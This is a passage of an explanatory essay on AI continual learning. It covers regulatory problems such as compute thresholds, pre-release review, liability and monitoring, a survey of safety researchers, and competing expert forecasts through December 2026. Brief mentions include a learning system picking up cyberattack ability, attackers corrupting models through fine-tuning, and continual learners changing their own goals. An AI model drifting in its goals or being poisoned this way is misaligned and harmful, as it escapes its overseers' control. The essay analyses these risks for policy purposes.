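A rough calculation supports the point. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights that learned from 10 million tokens a day would therefore use

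6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a day

If the system's original training had used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the Act's threshold, it would need more than 450 years of learning at work to cross that threshold, but it might learn to carry out a cyberattack in a few months.

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government's actions since then amount to a licensing system in practice. Such a review works best when a model has a clear release date and stays the same afterwards. At one update every five hours, Cursor could produce 144 versions of its model in 30 days. The government couldn't review every version, and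 if it reviewed only the first, it would miss whatever the model learned later. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell how it would treat a model that keeps learning.

Wilf-Townsend also considers who should be liable for harm. Suppose a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent gradually and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through use. The agent caused the change but probably had no way to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer controls what the model becomes. With frozen models, the people who understand a model best usually also decide how it behaves, which makes AI companies an obvious target for regulation.

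Some experts favour regulating AI companies instead of individual models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after a company had finished its work. This objection is weaker when the company runs the model on its own servers, as Cursor does, because it can decide which updates to allow. It is much stronger for an open-weight model that learns on a customer's computer.

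Regulators could instead require continuous monitoring of models in use, which both Wilf-Townsend and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative discuss. This would deal with outdated tests but could expose private information. To find out what the accounts agent had learned, an inspector might have to read the building firm's invoices, its emails to suppliers and its notes on how the finance director likes her reports.

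## What experts predicted and when

The sooner models that keep learning arrive, the sooner regulators will need rules for them. Experts have given dates from 2026 to about 2040, but they were not all predicting the same thing.

### Nine safety researchers

In 2026, the essay series that includes *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also surveyed AI safety researchers. Nine respondents agreed to have their answers published, including Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and Nikola Jurkovic of METR. Every question was optional, so a question could have fewer than nine published answers.

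Seven people estimated the chance that continual learners would be widespread within three years. Five put it below 50%, three of them below 30%. Six people estimated the chance that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. Four put it above 50%, three of them above 70%. "Transformative" meant able to do, without human help, the tasks that make up most full-time jobs worldwide or earn more than half of all wages. These answers are compatible if transformative AI is more than three years away, or if continual learners become powerful before they become common.

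Small changes in wording affected the answers. One respondent gave widespread continual learners a 40% chance, but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the wait to be 10 to 15 years. According to two comments, the survey's definition of continual learning excludes a model that writes its own skill files. According to another, continual learning might be much closer than the writers imagined, because the agents AI companies use internally may already share a lot through code and skill files.

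All the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 numerical questions. For instance, everyone expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through fine-tuning. The highest and lowest estimates were 70 percentage points apart on each of the three forecasting questions. Eight of nine people expected continual learners to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to significantly change the goals of early transformative systems.

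The writers call the survey "fairly low-effort" and acknowledge that it needed a more systematic method, more respondents and more established experts. They also changed their essays considerably afterwards. A simple calculation shows how little the majorities mean. If AI safety researchers in general were evenly split on the question about transformative AI, the chance that at least four of six people picked at random would answer above 50% is

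(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 34%

The respondents were not a random sample, and people who agree to comment on essays about continual learning may consider the topic unusually important. The survey is good evidence that informed people disagree, but we can infer very little from it about what most researchers in the field believe.

### Five forecasts of different things

The best-known forecasts come from Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

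| Forecaster | Made in | What he predicted | Date | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032, at even odds | No new date in August 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same ability | End of 2028, at even odds | Only to his related forecast for programming |
| Amodei | July 2025 | Continual learning is less difficult than it seems | None | In early 2026, a "good chance" within a year or two |
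| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents overcome several weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About a decade, so around 2035 | None known |
| Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 | None known |

Patel set the most demanding test. After six months, an AI video editor would have to understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He gave an earlier date, 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, a job he thought would take a competent manager a week. He therefore expected AI to handle long, complicated tasks about four years before it learned as people do.

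Kokotajlo replied that their only serious disagreement was about learning. In mid-2025 he expected AI to surpass human programmers in about early 2028. AI research would then speed up so much that an advance otherwise likely in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. His date for learning therefore depends on his date for programming, which he has changed more than once. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its forecasts had become slightly shorter again by August. If Kokotajlo still expects learning to follow soon after programming, his date for learning is again close to the one he gave in mid-2025.

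Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied to Patel, agreed that AI research would probably come first, but did not expect learning to catch up so quickly. He thought AI would probably automate AI research fully before it could learn from as little data as the best humans. It could compensate by using far more computing power and data than a person. On this view, the first transformative systems might still be worse learners than people, which is a reason to doubt that they would need to learn on the job as people do.

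Amodei made his original remark on the Big Technology Podcast (2025). He mainly argued that AI would transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He imagined ten million Nobel prize winners who could not read new textbooks, and thought they would still make many breakthroughs in biology. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem are the closest example so far of this thought experiment, although OpenAI switched them to a newer model version partway through.

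On the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Patel asked Amodei when he could expect an AI editor to be as good as a human editor who had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at about even odds, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. But the AI he described would prepare by watching earlier interviews, reading what viewers wrote about them, studying past edits and questioning Patel's staff, so it might match the experienced editor without learning much from its own work. Amodei's forecast could come true for video editing even if AI remained poor at jobs that leave no such records.

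Karpathy's ten-year estimate covers more than continual learning. He also thought that agents were not intelligent enough, could not use computers properly and could not handle enough kinds of input, so continual learning could arrive well before 2035 without contradicting him. Transformer separately quotes him as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning, but this doesn't give a date, because those papers could take one year or ten.

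Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, is about what would happen once AI could learn this way. He expects companies to release their best models sooner, because a model that customers can't use isn't learning from them. He notes that Anthropic had used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it to the public in June. He also thinks governments should inspect AI companies monthly or quarterly instead of concentrating on tests before release. These predictions are plausible if most learning comes from customers' work, but none of them is about how soon that will happen.

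### A score of zero for memory

Two expert assessments from October 2025 tried to measure how far AI still had to go. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It used a theory of human intelligence to divide these abilities into ten equally weighted areas. Overall, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Long-term memory storage was the only area in which both models scored zero.

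The memory tests include recalling the name of someone the user met yesterday, summarising the ending of a draft novel from the day before, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They mainly measure whether an AI remembers, rather than whether it gets better at its work. An editor who still misjudged which jokes to cut could get full marks for remembering every conversation with Patel.

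An agent that had saved notes could easily answer many of these questions. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searchable databases as workarounds that can hide the lack of a real memory. They suggest that a real memory might continually adjust the model's weights through a small add-on. The same agent could therefore score zero or most of the ten points, depending on whether the examiner counted its notes as memory.

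There is also disagreement about how much a zero should count. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let a high score for speed make up for having no lasting memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses ways of averaging that punish weak areas more heavily. One is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

A system with nine perfect scores and a zero for memory has an ordinary average of 90% but a geometric mean of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a single total could mislead people about such a system, and recommend publishing all ten scores. This is the best solution because the ordinary average makes the lack of memory look minor, while a strict geometric mean would give both GPT-5 and a pocket calculator a zero.

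The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made the second assessment. For *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues reviewed research and interviewed experts to find out what prevented AI from automating most cognitive labour. One of their eight indicators of progress was continual learning after deployment. AISI's summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, treats continual learning as part of adaptability and also covers other weaknesses, such as unreliability and poor performance on long tasks.

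Some of the experts AISI interviewed thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. This is striking because most of the interviewees believed that scaling up language models would be enough to produce AGI, so they might have been expected to see fewer obstacles. But the summary does not give the number of experts who held this view, and a group selected this way does not represent the whole field.

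AISI suggested watching whether models that adapt their own weights, such as SEAL, moved from lab demonstrations into real applications. By December 2026 this had only partly happened. Cursor was updating a commercial model's weights from real use, but its engineers still had to design and repair the rewards.

### The record in December 2026

Douglas's forecast is the only one of the five with a deadline in 2026. Whether it has come true depends on what he meant by "solved".

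| Possible meaning | Record in December 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system remembers things between sessions | ChatGPT already did this in 2025 | Yes, before he predicted it |
| Saved text makes agents better at their work | Agents usually improve on benchmarks, but their notes sometimes make them worse | Partly |
| A company regularly updates a model's weights from real use | Cursor does this several times a day for programming | Yes, in a narrow field |
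| AI learns any office job as well as a person | No system has shown this | No |

The first meaning is too weak, because it would mean Douglas predicted nothing new. The last is probably stricter than he intended. AI companies made real progress on the two in between in 2026, but it is hard to call the problem solved. In April, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) concluded that most deployed AI systems still did not learn from experience after training. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that memory features were widely used, but that changing a model's weights after release was still being researched. This progress could reasonably satisfy someone who needs an agent to remember a firm's payment rules, but not someone who wants a colleague that improves with practice.

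Zvi Mowshowitz expected it to become clear within the year that skill files and context were good enough, but that is not yet clear. In August, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still argued that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to rely on notes between sessions. The best evidence for Mowshowitz's view comes from coding agents, while the agents that ran shops and cafés support Patel's.

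In his reply to Patel, Kokotajlo also predicted intermediate steps in which developers would add a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He expected a clumsy version of this in early 2027. Cursor already updates its model more often than that, but Kokotajlo was describing the most advanced models, which developers still normally freeze at release. This part of his forecast has only a few months left to come true.

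Patel expected the public to see "a broken early version" of continual learning long before one that learned like a person. Cursor's updates and Anthropic's dreaming both fit that description, but so would almost any partial success. If the early version arrived in 2026, his guess that human-level learning would take another five to ten years puts it between 2031 and 2036, which is consistent with his original date.

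The earliest date in Amodei's forecast for a video editor is early 2027, and Patel could test the forecast with his own staff. He could hire a new human editor and give two copies of an AI the same archive of interviews and past edits. One copy would also receive his corrections for six months, while the other would start each episode with only the archive. Patel would then judge the edits without knowing who had made them. If both copies matched the human editor, Amodei would be right that reading can replace months on the job. If only the corrected copy did, the AI would have learned from its work.
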